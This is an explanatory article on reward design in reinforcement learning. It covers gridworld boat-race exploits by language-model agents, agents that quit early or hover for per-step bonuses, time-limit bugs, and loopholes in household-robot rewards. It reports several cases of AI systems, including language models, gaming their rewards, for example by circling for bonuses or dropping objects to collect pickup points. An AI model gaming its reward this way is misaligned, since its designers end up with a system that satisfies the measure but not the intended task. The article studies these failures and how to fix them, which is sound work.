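| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |
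| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |

Çağatan and Zhao interpret the low scores as reward hacking, but the scores look more like confusion. In one episode, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two squares from step 36 onward, even though its reasoning mentioned the oscillation. An agent that games a reward should earn a lot of it, but GPT-5-mini earned less than half of what was available, and Qwen3-235B-Instruct lost points on both measures. These models had not been told what to do. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct the goal helped a great deal, though it still did much worse than the Thinking version, which worked out the laps from the grid alone. All four models date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

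The training experiments are better evidence. Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. Their algorithm, GRPO, samples several attempts at a task and reinforces those that earn more than the others in the group. Before training, all four models scored below −20 on both the visible reward and the hidden score. During training, all four settled on moving back and forth across one arrow. The two largest reached a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0, although the largest model's run had not fully converged. Language models start with far more knowledge than A2C or Rainbow, the agents tested in 2017, but they learned the same exploit from the same reward.

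Çağatan and Zhao explain this as a failure of exploration, in which the models never try a full lap because they are competent enough to find a nearby reward at once. That may be how the models arrive at the exploit, but more exploration would not reliably stop them from using it, because completing laps would not earn them any more visible reward.

Exploration matters more in another of the gridworlds, where a shortcut to the goal crosses a forbidden square. The visible reward deducts 30 points for crossing the square only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time, while the hidden measure always deducts them. A prompt that encouraged exploration only made the model settle on the shortcut later. A longer record of its own moves did not help, and neither did a version of the algorithm that assigns credit to individual steps. In all their training environments, the researchers also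 tried a bonus for random variation in the model's output. A small bonus did not stop the exploits, and one ten times as large made the output incoherent.

Language models can also lose a good policy without any change to their weights. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a 20-step version of the race. The model at first ran perfect laps, earning 10 visible points and a hidden score of 20. Gallego then had it review its attempts and write rules for itself, based only on the visible reward. After three rounds, the median run earned −5 visible points and a hidden score of −10. Gallego calls this reward hacking, but the visible reward fell too, so the model had drawn the wrong lessons from its attempts.

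When the model also received a warning after every anticlockwise move, it kept running perfect laps. Giving such warnings requires someone who can recognise a wrong move, but not necessarily write down the right policy. The warnings also have to be fairly reliable. In one test, false warnings on 5 percent of the harmless steps sent the model the wrong way, although higher rates did not.

### Three ways to close the loop

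A designer could delete the bonuses and reward only completed laps. On a ring of eight squares, this would make learning only a little harder. One of the four moves goes clockwise, one goes anticlockwise and two hit a wall, so by a rough calculation a boat moving at random gets a full lap ahead in about a quarter of all 100-step episodes. On a ring of 80 squares, it would practically never get a lap ahead. For a long course, the designer will therefore want to keep some kind of bonus but stop the agent from collecting it forever.

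The first repair is to pay each bonus only once per episode. The second is to remove the targets' ability to grow back. The third is to pay only for new progress, meaning that the boat earns a bonus when it gets farther around the course than it has been before in that episode. In the gridworld, with 100 steps and the usual step cost, these rules give the following visible returns:

| Rule | Laps throughout | One lap, then idling | Back and forth |
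|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 50 | −88 | 50 |
| Each arrow pays once, or disappears after use | −88 | −88 | −97 |
| Only new progress pays | 50 | −88 | −97 |

All three repairs make moving back and forth a bad choice. But if each arrow gives its bonus only once, the agent has no reason to run a second lap. For a race of several laps, the designer would have to renew the bonuses after each completed lap, which is close to rewarding new progress.

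Giving each bonus only once still rewards an untrained agent the first time it hits a target, so early learning should hardly slow down. Later learning becomes harder, because the agent has to track which bonuses it has already collected. With 20 targets, there are about a million combinations. An agent that stores a separate estimate for every state would have to learn each combination it meets from scratch, while a neural network needs only 20 more inputs and can generalise between combinations.

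If used targets disappear for good, the agent can see which ones are left and needs no extra record. As under the first repair, it loses the guidance of each target it has hit. The designer must also be able to change the game. If the agent is later trained further in a game where targets reappear, the incentive to circle will return. Under either repair, the boat also needs a reward for crossing the finish line, or it may collect every target and then stop.

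Rewarding only new progress should slow learning least, because the agent gets a signal all along the route. It requires a measure of progress and a record of the farthest point reached. However, a boat that has fallen back gets no reward, and so no guidance, until it passes its previous farthest point. Potential-based shaping would guide the boat over that stretch, because it subtracts reward when the boat moves back and adds reward when it regains the lost ground.

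Designers can easily leave out the record of the farthest point. *Digital Twin Supervised Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2025) uses a reward function that rewards an underwater vehicle for each step forward through a corridor and, like the bicycle's reward, doesn't penalize it for moving back. The reward for a forward step also increases as the vehicle nears the exit, so going back and forth yields the most reward just short of the exit.

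## Step costs, and agents that quit early or delay the end

A step cost encourages speed, but it also makes the agent more willing to take risks. If the cost is high enough, the agent does better by failing quickly than by trying to succeed. A positive reward at every step has the opposite effect and gives the agent a reason to delay the end of the episode.

### Ten best policies for one small grid

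The standard illustration comes from *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. An agent moves around a grid with two exits, worth +1 and −1. Reaching either exit ends the episode.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | | | | +1 exit |
| Middle row | | wall | | −1 exit |
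| Bottom row | start | | | |

The agent moves in its intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to the left or right of that direction with probability 0.1 each. If it bumps into a wall, it stays where it is. It receives the same reward in every square except the exits, which is −0.04 in the textbook's main version.

If nothing slips, the agent can reach the +1 exit in five moves, either up the left side and along the top or along the bottom and up the third column. The second route leads right past the −1 exit. Solving the grid's equations without discounting gives these results for an agent that begins at the start square:

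| Reward per step | Best policy | Ends at −1 | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1.65 | Goes along the bottom to the −1 exit | 89% | 5.0 |
| −1.65 to −1.56 | The same, but heads for +1 if it slips into the square left of −1 | 79% | 5.1 |
| −1.56 to −0.73 | Goes along the bottom, then up past −1 to +1 | 19% | 5.9 |
| −0.73 to −0.45 | Goes up the left side and along the top | 3.6% | 6.3 |
| −0.45 to −0.085 | The same, but backs out of the corner below −1 | 2.7% | 6.4 |
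| −0.085 to −0.027 | The same, but returns to the left side after slipping onto the bottom row | 1.4% | 6.7 |
| −0.027 to 0 | Takes no risk at all | 0% | 7.7 |
| Above 0 | Never leaves | 0% | No end |

Russell and Norvig count ten best policies in all. The other two differ only in squares that an agent following them from the start never enters. The textbook gives four of the thresholds: −1.6284, −0.4278, −0.0850 and −0.0221. The last two are correct, but the first two should be −1.6497 and −0.4526.

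A hint in *Exercise 17.7*, which accompanies the textbook, explains how to find the thresholds. The value of any fixed policy equals the average payoff at the exit plus the reward per step times the average number of steps, so plotting value against the reward per step gives a straight line. Two policies are equally good where their lines cross.

For example, the policy for step rewards just below −0.027 ends at the −1 exit in 1.37 percent of episodes. Each of these episodes scores 2 points less than one that reaches +1, so the risk lowers the score by 0.027 points on average. Avoiding the risk takes one extra step, so the agent should take it once the penalty per step exceeds 0.027 points.

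Avoiding all risk can look odd. In the corner below the −1 exit, the cautious agent pushes against the bottom wall until it slips to the left. It needs 20.3 steps on average to reach +1 from that corner. Moving left directly would take only 10.3 steps on average but would end at −1 one time in nine. Pushing against the wall is better when a step costs less than 0.022 points.

Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, writes that policies generally become more cautious as conditions improve. A designer who chooses a step cost is therefore also choosing how much risk the agent should accept to save time. Here, changing the step cost from −0.02 to −0.1 raises the failure rate from zero to 2.7 percent.

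### When failing at once is the better choice

The table assumes that the agent already knows the best policy, in which case only a very high step cost sends it to the −1 exit on purpose. For an agent that is still learning, that exit can be attractive at a much lower step cost. Hahsler, in *MDP*, programmed the same grid with a cost of 0.04 per move and ran a randomly chosen policy for 1,000 episodes of up to 100 moves. The agent never reached an exit and lost 4 points every time. With a policy this bad, it would lose less by walking straight to the −1 exit.

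To see when quitting pays, suppose an agent succeeds with probability p and earns R points if it does. An attempt takes T steps on average, whether or not it succeeds, and each step costs c. The agent can also end the episode at once for a penalty of d. Without discounting, trying earns pR − cT on average and quitting earns −d. Trying therefore pays only if

pR − cT > −d.

Suppose an agent has a success rate of p = 0.3, a reward for success of R = 10, a step cost of c = 0.1, an attempt length of T = 50 steps and a quitting penalty of d = 1. Trying has an expected return of 3 − 5 = −2 and quitting returns −1, so the agent should quit. Trying would be better if the success rate rose above 0.4, the step cost fell below 0.08, the attempt took fewer than 40 steps or the quitting penalty rose above 2.

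*The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes a Chinese computer game in which AI wolves hunted sheep. The designers gave a wolf 10 points for catching a sheep, and deducted 1 point for hitting a rock and 0.1 points for each second that passed. After the first 20,000 rounds of training, the wolves were getting worse at catching sheep. They had learned to run into a rock and die, because they lost fewer points that way than by chasing sheep without catching them.

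One of the designers said the main problem was too little training, and after more training the wolf did learn to catch sheep. This fits the quitting condition, because a wolf that catches a sheep within 110 seconds earns more than one that hits the rock. A skilled wolf therefore had no reason to quit, unlike the racing boat, which had a reason to circle however skilled it was. But designers can't assume an agent will get past the quitting stage, since an agent that always quits gets no practice at the task.

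Agents can also quit for reasons other than a step cost. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of Krakovna's list, includes an agent in the game *Road Runner* that killed itself at the end of the first level to avoid losing in the second.

A designer can remove the incentive to quit early by charging a failed agent for the steps it did not use. If each step costs c points and an episode lasts at most N steps, every failure then costs cN points, whenever it happens. The agent gains nothing by failing sooner, and any chance of success makes continuing worthwhile. The designer could instead pay a bonus for unused steps only when the agent succeeds, which has the same effect because it adds cN points to every outcome.

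### Rewards for staying near the goal

In the grid, without discounting, any positive reward r per step keeps the agent from leaving, because it can collect an unlimited total by staying. With discounting, waiting one more step for the final reward R increases the agent's return if r is larger than (1 − γ)R.

Suppose the cup robot earns 0.5 points for every step the cup is within 10 centimetres of the shelf, and 20 points for setting it down. At γ = 0.99, holding the cup near the shelf forever is worth 50 points, so the robot never sets it down. Hovering forever is worth more than delivering the cup whenever the reward per step is above 0.2 points. Under a time limit and without discounting, even a tiny reward per step would make it best to hover until the last moment and then deliver the cup.

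The designer of a care robot covered in a later section also gave a reward at every step for correct placement. Krakovna's list includes a simulated pancake-making robot that learned to throw the pancake as high as possible to keep it off the ground longer.

Simulated walking robots often receive a small survival bonus for each step they stay upright. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control Hopper, a one-legged robot that earns this bonus plus a reward for moving forward. When future rewards were not discounted, an agent that could not observe the remaining time learned to stay in place and collect the bonus.

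A designer can subtract a constant from the reward at each step so that the agent no longer gains by hovering. In a task that never ends, this would lower every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy would stay the same. If the task can end, long episodes lose more return than short ones, and subtracting too much gives the agent a reason to quit.

### Learned rewards that are always positive or always negative

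This bias can also affect rewards that no one wrote by hand. In adversarial imitation learning, the designer provides expert demonstrations instead of a reward. A neural network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a given step came from the expert, and the agent's reward increases with D. Two common formulas for this reward are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive.

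*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) uses a very small example to show how positive rewards can go wrong. An expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The discriminator gives these two moves rewards of about 0.30 and 0.48, and gives almost nothing for moving back from state 2 to state 1. At γ = 0.99, an agent that copies the expert earns about 0.77 in total. An agent that goes back once before moving on to the goal earns about 1.06, because it collects the first reward twice.

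The sign of the reward can matter more than what the discriminator has learned. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper with an untrained discriminator that gave every step a probability of 0.5, and therefore the same positive reward. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's score, because this reward acts as a survival bonus and staying upright scores well in Hopper.

The same formula failed completely on tasks that the agent should finish quickly. In one, a simulated robot arm had to reach a block, and in another, it had to push one block next to another. Even with 600 human demonstrations, the agent did not learn to copy the expert.

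Negative rewards cause the opposite problem. A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator easily tells the agent's poor steps from the expert's, so most rewards are negative. The agent then often learns to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

Both problems arise because the algorithm assigns zero reward to every step after the episode ends. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore added an artificial state that the agent enters at the end of the episode and never leaves, and had the discriminator learn a reward for it. If this reward is 0.3 per step, ending the episode adds about 30 to the discounted return at γ = 0.99, and an agent that reaches the goal no longer loses reward by finishing. If the expert rarely ends an episode early, the discriminator can give a low reward to an agent that does.

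With this change, the robot arm quickly learned from the human demonstrations. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out that the change has practical drawbacks, since it turns a task of limited length into an endless one and programmers have to add the extra state to every environment.

### When time runs out

Most training programs stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. The effect on what the agent learns depends on whether its algorithm treats the cutoff as a real ending.

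Many algorithms, including those that store Q-values, base each update partly on the estimated value of the next state. When an episode ends naturally, such as when a robot falls over, there is no next state, so they use the reward alone. Pardo and colleagues call it a common mistake to also use the reward alone when a time limit interrupts a task that would otherwise continue. If the task has a step cost, this mistake makes the agent overestimate the value of running out of time, because the update leaves out the costs of later steps.

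The remedy for such tasks is to keep adding the next state's estimated value to the learning target when time runs out. Pardo and colleagues tested this in a grid world with a cost of 1 per step and a limit of 200 steps, and the agent learned much faster. They also trained Hopper on 200-step episodes, and it learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

When the time limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time is left. In Russell and Norvig's grid, an agent in the third column of the bottom row with three steps left must go straight up past the −1 exit to have any chance of reaching +1. With 100 steps left, it can take the long way around. If it can't observe the time left, it has to act the same way in both cases.

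In an even simpler test by Pardo and colleagues, an agent can wait, which scores 0, or jump into a trap, which earns 1 point and then loses 1 point on each step after that. The best policy is to jump at the last step, but an agent that can't observe the time can do no better than never jumping.

A Hopper agent that was given the remaining time and a limit of 300 steps learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This was the right policy for covering as much ground as possible in 300 steps. A designer who wanted a robot that keeps hopping would have specified the wrong task, since the robot would fall if the episode continued.

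### A bonus for finishing in fewer rounds

Designers of language-model agents have their own reason to encourage speed, because every call to the model costs money. Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to encourage it in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*. They trained a small model on tasks of up to 20 rounds, where a round is one call to the model plus any commands it issues. A program checked whether the agent had succeeded.

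The basic reward was +1 for success and −1 for failure. One variant added a bonus of up to 1 point for succeeding in fewer rounds, another added up to 0.1 points for using less computing time, and a third combined the two. The agent received these bonuses only when it succeeded, so it could not gain by failing quickly, and every success earned more than any failure.

The researchers tested the agents on versions of the tasks that they had not used in training:

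| Reward | Success within 5 rounds, selected version | Success within 20 rounds, selected version | Success within 20 rounds, after 1,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 50% | 88% | 83% |
| With round bonus | 80% | 90% | 75% |
| With time bonus | 67% | 90% | 87% |
| With both | 63% | 87% | 79% |

The selected versions of the agent had trained for 200 to 400 steps. The round bonus made the agent much faster at that stage, but by step 1,000 it had lowered the success rate by 8 points, with or without the time bonus. Success on the training tasks stayed high. Normann and colleagues suggest that the bonus taught the agent to try familiar solutions before looking for evidence that they would work. They kept the small time bonus and used the agent from step 300.

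Each success rate comes from only 100 runs, so either 8-point drop could be due to chance, although the drop is more convincing because it appears in both comparisons. The round bonus was also ten times the time bonus, and a smaller round bonus might have done less harm.

### Setting a step cost from the length of the task

A designer can use the quitting condition to choose a step cost, but needs to estimate how long the task takes a beginner as well as a skilled agent. Suppose the cup robot should need 40 steps and the episode stops after 400. Success earns 20 points, and knocking the cup off the table loses 5 points and ends the episode.

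With a step cost of 0.05, a skilled robot that finishes in 40 steps loses 2 points, a tenth of the success reward. But a beginner that never succeeds loses 20 points if it keeps trying until time runs out at 400 steps, and only 5 if it knocks the cup off the table at once. To remove this incentive to quit early, the step cost has to be below 5/400 = 0.0125. A step cost of 0.01 meets this condition, but a skilled robot then loses only 0.4 points more by taking 80 steps instead of 40.

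To strengthen the incentive, the designer can give the robot 0.05 points for each unused step, but only when it succeeds. The robot then earns 38 points for a delivery at step 40 and 36 at step 80, and a robot that is still learning the task has no reason to knock the cup over.

The designer still has to check what risks the robot will take to save time. Suppose a shortcut saves 10 steps but raises the chance of knocking the cup over by one percentage point. With an ordinary step cost, an accident forfeits the 20-point reward and brings a 5-point penalty, so the added risk lowers the average score by 0.25 points. The robot will take the shortcut if the step cost is more than 0.025 points. It will also take the shortcut with the bonus for unused steps, because the saved steps add 0.5 points and the added risk subtracts only about 0.43 on average.

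These figures leave out discounting, which also penalizes delay. At γ = 0.99, a 10-step delay just before delivery lowers the value of the robot's 20-point reward by about 1.9 points, so the robot would take the shortcut even without a step cost. At γ = 0.999, the same delay lowers it by about 0.2 points, and without a step cost the robot would choose the safer route.

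## The reward for tidying a simulated home, term by term

The cup robot is an invented example, but researchers have trained simulated robots on very similar tasks and published the rewards they used. In the general task, called object rearrangement, a robot has to bring the objects in a room or home into a goal state, which a user can specify with coordinates, pictures or words. Dhruv Batra and colleagues proposed this task in 2020 as a shared challenge for research on robots that see and act in physical spaces.

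*Habitat 2.0* (Szot, Clegg and colleagues, 2021) introduced a fast simulator for such tasks and a set of three household chores called the Home Assistant Benchmark. The paper gives the reward for each of the robot's skills, so readers can check every term for loopholes like the one in the bicycle's reward.

### Three chores and a 15-centimetre rule

The robot is a simulated copy of Fetch, a commercial model with a wheeled base, a seven-joint arm and a gripper. It has cameras on its head and arm, and it works in a furnished apartment whose layout varies.

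| Chore | What the robot has to do | Step limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy House | Move five objects to their places on open surfaces | 5,000 |
| Prepare Groceries | Take two objects out of an open fridge and put another one in | 4,000 |
| Set Table | Take a bowl from a closed drawer and a fruit from a closed fridge, put the fruit in the bowl on the table, and close the drawer and fridge | 4,500 |

The robot receives the starting and target coordinates of each object it has to move. It succeeds if all of these objects end up within 15 centimetres of their targets, in any orientation, so a bowl placed upside down passes. The rule ignores the other objects in the apartment, of which there are five on each surface. For individual skills, an episode fails if the robot hits things too hard, but the team dropped this limit when it tested whole chores, so a robot could pass Tidy House after sweeping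 everything else onto the floor.

Grasping is much easier in the simulator than in reality. If the robot chooses to grasp when its gripper is within 15 centimetres of an object, the simulator moves the nearest object into the gripper. The object never slips out.

### The reward for picking up one object

The skill called Pick is the simplest part of these chores. The robot stands in front of a cluttered surface and has 200 steps to grasp a given object and bring its arm back to a resting position. The gripper can move at most 1.5 centimetres per step. The full reward has eight terms:

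| Term | Points | Exploit it invites or blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Success: target in the gripper, arm at rest | 20 | Invites the robot to disregard everything else on the surface |
| Picking up the target | 5 | Invites repeated pickups |
| Moving the gripper toward the target, before the grasp | 20 per metre, and −20 per metre for moving away | Blocks circling |
| Moving the arm toward its resting position, after the grasp | 20 per metre, and −20 per metre for moving away | Blocks stopping after the pickup bonus |
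| Contact force of C newtons | −max(0.001C, 1.0) at every step | Should block pushing through clutter |
| Total force above 5,000 newtons | −10, and the episode ends | Blocks violent shortcuts |
| Picking up the wrong object | −5, and the episode ends | Blocks grabbing whatever is nearest |
| Dropping the target | −5 | Blocks repeated pickups |

If the gripper starts 80 centimetres from the target, it has to travel 65 centimetres before it can grasp, and that travel earns 13 points. The pickup earns 5 points, the way back another 13, and success 20. Without the collision term, the total is 51 points, of which only 20 are for success.

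The two distance terms avoid the bicycle's problem because they penalize the robot for moving away. Each is a potential-based reward except that it leaves out the discount factor.

The collision terms measure force, which is only a rough stand-in for damage. A robot may need very little force to push a light cup off a table. The force limit still affects how the robot moves. Szot and colleagues trained some robots without cameras, and these still picked up the target in 78 percent of episodes in new apartment layouts by moving slowly and feeling their way. They exceeded the force limit twice as often as robots that could see, and grabbed the wrong object three times as often. In a separate test with a single counter, very low force limits made robots more cautious, and they succeeded more often.

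With cameras, the trained policy succeeded in 91.7 percent of episodes under familiar conditions, 74.7 percent with new objects and 52.7 percent with new kinds of furniture. These results are from 2021 and are weak evidence of what robots can do now.

### A collision charge of at least one point

As printed, the collision term is the larger of 0.001C and 1. The robot would therefore lose at least 1 point at every step, even if it touched nothing. Any contact below 1,000 newtons would be penalized the same as no contact.

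This would turn the term into a large penalty on every step. At full speed, the gripper earns only 0.3 points per step for approaching the target. The successful episode above takes about 88 steps, so its return would fall from 51 to −37. If a wrong object came within reach after 20 centimetres, the robot could grab it after 14 steps, having earned 4 points for the approach and lost 14 to the collision term and 5 to the fine. Its return would be −15, so failing early would score higher than succeeding, as it did for the wolves that ran into rocks.

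The most likely explanation is that "max" is a misprint for "min". The penalty would then rise with the force, up to 1 point per step. A contact of 100 newtons would subtract 0.1 points, and a step without contact would subtract nothing. The successful episode would keep its 51 points if the robot touched nothing, and grabbing the wrong object would earn −1.

The paper does not comment on the term, which appears in the same form in three formulas. The reward for putting an object down also looks wrong. It gives the robot 20 points per metre for bringing the object closer to its target and, at the same time, 20 points per metre for bringing its arm closer to the resting position. If the target and the resting position lie in opposite directions, the two terms cancel and the robot gets no guidance. The second term makes sense only after the robot has let go of the object.

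A designer should work out the return of a few simple episodes before copying a published reward. The printed formula here subtracts 200 points from a robot that stands still for 200 steps without touching anything, when it should subtract none.

### Why the gripper stays closed

Once the robot has picked up the target, the training program ignores any command to open the gripper for the rest of the episode. Szot and colleagues say this is to prevent the robot from dropping the object. It also means the robot can collect the pickup bonus only once. Since objects never slip, the penalty for dropping the target should never apply.

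Without the lock, the fine would matter a lot. Suppose the robot can pick up the object, drop it five steps later and pick it up again on the next step. With a bonus of 5 for each pickup and no fine, repeating this forever is worth about 85 points at γ = 0.99, so the robot would have no reason to finish.

With a fine of 5, the bonus and the fine cancel if there is no discounting. At γ = 0.99 they do not quite cancel, because the fine comes later. One cycle is worth

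5 − 0.99⁵ × 5 ≈ 0.245 points.

The designer can remove this remainder by writing the bonus as a potential, which is 5 while the robot holds the object and 0 otherwise. By the shaping formula, the pickup then earns 0.99 × 5 − 0 = 4.95 points. Each of the next four steps, while the robot still holds the object, earns 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05 points, and the drop earns −5. Discounted to the moment of the pickup, these rewards sum to exactly zero.

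The remaining 0.245 points are a small fault. Repeating the cycle forever would earn about 4.2 points, while picking up the object once and keeping hold of it earns 5, so the penalty already removes the reason to repeat the pickup. However, a robot that picks up the object and later drops it still earns slightly more than one that leaves it alone.

The distance terms would cause a larger problem without the lock, because they measure different distances before and after the grasp. Suppose the robot from the earlier example carries the object 50 centimetres toward the resting position, drops it, and follows it back down:

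- Carrying the object earns 10 points.
- Dropping it costs 5. If it falls straight back to its old place, it ends up 65 centimetres from the gripper, which costs another 13.
- Moving the gripper back down earns 10, because the robot is now approaching the target again.
- The second pickup earns 5.

The detour, in which the robot drops the object on purpose, earns 7 points in total. It takes about 68 steps, so the robot has time to do it once and still succeed within the 200-step limit. Without discounting, the robot would earn 58 points with the detour instead of 51. At γ = 0.99, the delay would reduce the return by more than the detour adds.

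The robot gains the 7 points because it earns reward for raising its arm while it holds the object, but loses none for leaving the resting position once its gripper is empty. A single potential that covered both phases would also subtract reward when the robot let go, so the detour would earn nothing. Locking the gripper is a simpler fix, which changes what the robot can do instead of what it earns, like removing the racing boat's targets once the boat has hit them.

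The lock is practical here because Pick never requires the robot to let go. For the skill of putting an object down, the program does the reverse and stops the robot from using its gripper again after it releases the object.

### One reward for a whole chore

The robot has to combine such skills to carry out a whole chore. In Tidy House, it must drive to an object, pick it up, drive to the target and put the object down, and do this five times. Szot and colleagues first tried to train a single policy for the whole task.

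The training program follows an order of skills set in advance. It starts with the reward for the first skill and switches to the reward for the next one when the robot completes it. The program works out the current stage only to choose the reward. The policy receives camera images, the robot's joint positions and the list of coordinates.

The stages only move forward, so the robot cannot earn an earlier stage's rewards again. This is similar to rewarding the racing boat only for new progress. But the reward includes no penalty for undoing the work of a completed stage. If the robot knocks the first object off its shelf while placing the second, it can still earn the full reward for every remaining stage, even though the chore has failed.

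The policy also has to infer from its images and memory which stage it has reached. In Set Table, the robot stands in front of the same drawer twice, and earns reward first for opening it and later for closing it.

The team could train individual skills to a reasonable standard, but a combined reward and training method for a whole chore "remained out of our reach despite prolonged effort". They note that their neural network's design did not reflect the division of the task into skills. Their experiments do not show whether the network, the switching reward or too little training contributed most to the failure.

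### The same robot with far more practice

Two years later, a team that included several of the same researchers showed in *Galactic* that the amount of training matters a great deal (Berges, Szot and colleagues, 2023). They built a much faster simulator by simplifying the physics, and trained a single policy in it for 5 billion steps in 46 hours, which they equate to 20 years of experience for a real robot. The policy learned to find an object, pick it up, carry it to another place and put it down, and succeeded in about 85 percent of episodes.

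The task was easier than the earlier chores. The robot had to move only one object, did not have to open anything, and had 500 steps. The reward was also simpler:

- 10 points for success
- 5 points for picking up the object
- 1 point per metre by which the gripper gets closer to the object
- 1 point per metre by which the object gets closer to its target
- a small charge for jerky arm movements

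Both distance terms apply all the time, so the program need not switch between stages. This also closes the loophole described above. A robot that carries the object, drops it and returns gains nothing from the distance terms if everything ends up where it started, at least without discounting. The terms still guide the robot through the task in the right order, because it can move the object only after reaching it.

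To test the effect of the simulator's speed, Berges and colleagues also trained the same network with the same reward in Habitat 2.0 for about the same length of time. Habitat 2.0 is slower, so the robot got only 200 million steps of training. By then it picked up the object in around 80 percent of episodes, earning a bonus of 5 points, but it never completed the task, which would have earned the success reward of 10. Its return was still rising, so it seems more likely that the robot was still learning than that it had settled for the bonus.

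Too little training therefore probably contributed to the 2021 failure, but longer training might not have been enough for chores with five objects or closed drawers. The simplified physics also matters. When the team moved the policy trained in Galactic to Habitat 2.0 without further training, its success rate on new episodes fell to 26.4 percent.

The reward in *Galactic* has no penalty for dropping the object. As printed, it gives 5 points for every pickup, so a robot that picked up and dropped the object on alternate steps could collect up to 1,250 points in an episode. Completing the task as intended earns about 15 points plus a few for distance. Yet robots that were free to drop the object anywhere succeeded in 79.6 percent of episodes. Either the training program gave the pickup bonus only once, or the robots did not learn to pick up and drop the object repeatedly.

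In the main version, the training program ignored any command to let go unless the gripper was close to the target. This raised the success rate to 84.7 percent. The restriction was meant to speed up learning, and it only partly closes the loophole, since a robot at the target could still repeatedly pick up the object and drop it there.

### Skills that hand over badly

Szot and colleagues got better results in 2021 when they trained a separate policy for each skill and used a planning program to order the skills. They gave the planner the correct steps for each chore.

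Tidy House takes 20 skills in sequence, including the drives between places. If each skill succeeded 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the robot would finish the chore 12 percent of the time. In the experiments, the success rate fell with each additional object the robot had to pick up or put down, even when the simulator handled the driving.

Each skill also depends on the one before it, because it starts wherever that one stopped. The team calls the resulting failures "hand-off problems". The robot parked where its arm could not do the next job, opened a drawer only partway, or knocked away an object that it needed later, leaving it out of reach.

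The rewards help explain these failures. The robot earns the driving skill's success reward of 10 points if it stops within 30 centimetres of a suitable spot and within 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, of the right direction. But in the training episodes for picking up and putting down objects, the robot's starting position varied by only 10 centimetres and its direction by 0.3 radians. The robot could therefore succeed at driving and still stop in a position from which it had rarely or never practised the next skill.

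A stricter success condition would make driving harder to learn. The team already found this skill difficult to train, partly because the robot is given only the object's position and has to work out where to stand. Having to learn when to stop also lowered the success rate by 20 percent.

A robot that practises one skill at a time is not rewarded for leaving things in good order for the next. The reward for picking up an object depends on that object, the arm and the force of any collisions. If the robot gently pushes a second object to the back of the fridge, it loses little or no reward, even though it may have to pick up that object next.

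### Success with a real grasp

Shukla, Tao and Su (2024), in *ManiSkill-HAB*, rebuilt the three chores with realistic grasping, so the robot has to close its gripper around an object and can lose hold of it. They kept the separate skills but changed how the robot practises them so that they fit together better. Each arm skill can also move the robot's base, and training starts from many positions around the object. For putting objects down, each practice episode starts with a grip that the trained picking policy produced.

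They also made the success conditions stricter. To complete a pickup, the robot must hold the object with its arm in the resting position, be almost still, and have stayed below the force limit. It therefore cannot succeed by swinging its arm through the resting position. They added a force limit for opening and closing drawers and fridges too. The earlier rewards for those skills had no collision penalty, so the robot could slam a door without losing reward.

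The results depend on when success is measured. For episodes in new apartment layouts, the table gives the percentage in which the robot met the success condition at some point and the percentage in which it still met it at the end. For each chore, the team trained a separate policy for every type of object.

| Skill and chore | Succeeded at some point | Still successful at the end |
|---|---|---|
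| Picking up, Tidy House | 77.5% | 69.4% |
| Picking up, Prepare Groceries | 72.3% | 53.5% |
| Picking up, Set Table | 88.5% | 70.0% |
| Putting down, Tidy House | 66.0% | 56.5% |
| Putting down, Prepare Groceries | 65.7% | 52.4% |
| Putting down, Set Table | 67.1% | 63.2% |

Most of the difference comes from robots that succeeded and then went over the force limit. This matters less in a whole chore, because the robot switches to its next skill as soon as it succeeds. But a designer who reports only the first column could miss that the policy hits things after succeeding.

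The condition for putting an object down leaves another gap. It requires the object to be within 15 centimetres of the target and the robot to be still, but it does not specify how the object gets there. In Prepare Groceries, the robots released the object farther away and let it drop into the permitted area about as often as they placed it at the target. Objects in the simulator cannot break, but dropping real groceries could damage them.

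Shukla and colleagues tried to correct this through imitation. They automatically sorted the robots' successful episodes and trained new policies to copy only those with careful placement. In new layouts, these policies placed the object about 2.6 times for every time they dropped it. Policies trained only on drops dropped it about 2.9 times for every placement. The choice of examples clearly changed the behaviour, but even the policies trained only on careful placement still dropped objects fairly often.

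Whole chores remained very difficult, even though the team let the simulator move the robot between places. Multiplying the average success rates for Tidy House gives only about a 3.5 percent chance of succeeding with all five objects. In Prepare Groceries, the completion rate fell sharply at the second object in the fridge, which suggests that the robot had disturbed the fridge's contents while taking out the first. The strict conditions explain only part of the difficulty, because no policy completed more than 20 percent of any chore even when the team removed the force limits and accepted an object anywhere on the right surface.

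### A charge for moving what should stay put

*Task Planning for Object Rearrangement in Multi-room Environments* (Mirakhor, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes a planning system for tidying several rooms. Unlike the rewards above, its reward directly penalizes the robot for displacing an object that was already in the right place. The system uses a trained policy to decide which object the robot should deal with next. The robot first explores the tidy home and records where everything belongs. The experimenters then move some of the objects, and the robot has to restore the original arrangement.

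The policy does not control the arm or the wheels, so its reward has no terms for gripping or collisions. It has four parts:

- If the policy selects a misplaced object, meaning one at least 10 centimetres from its proper position, it pays a cost equal to the distance the robot has to travel to fetch and deliver it.
- If it selects an object that should stay where it is, it pays a penalty.
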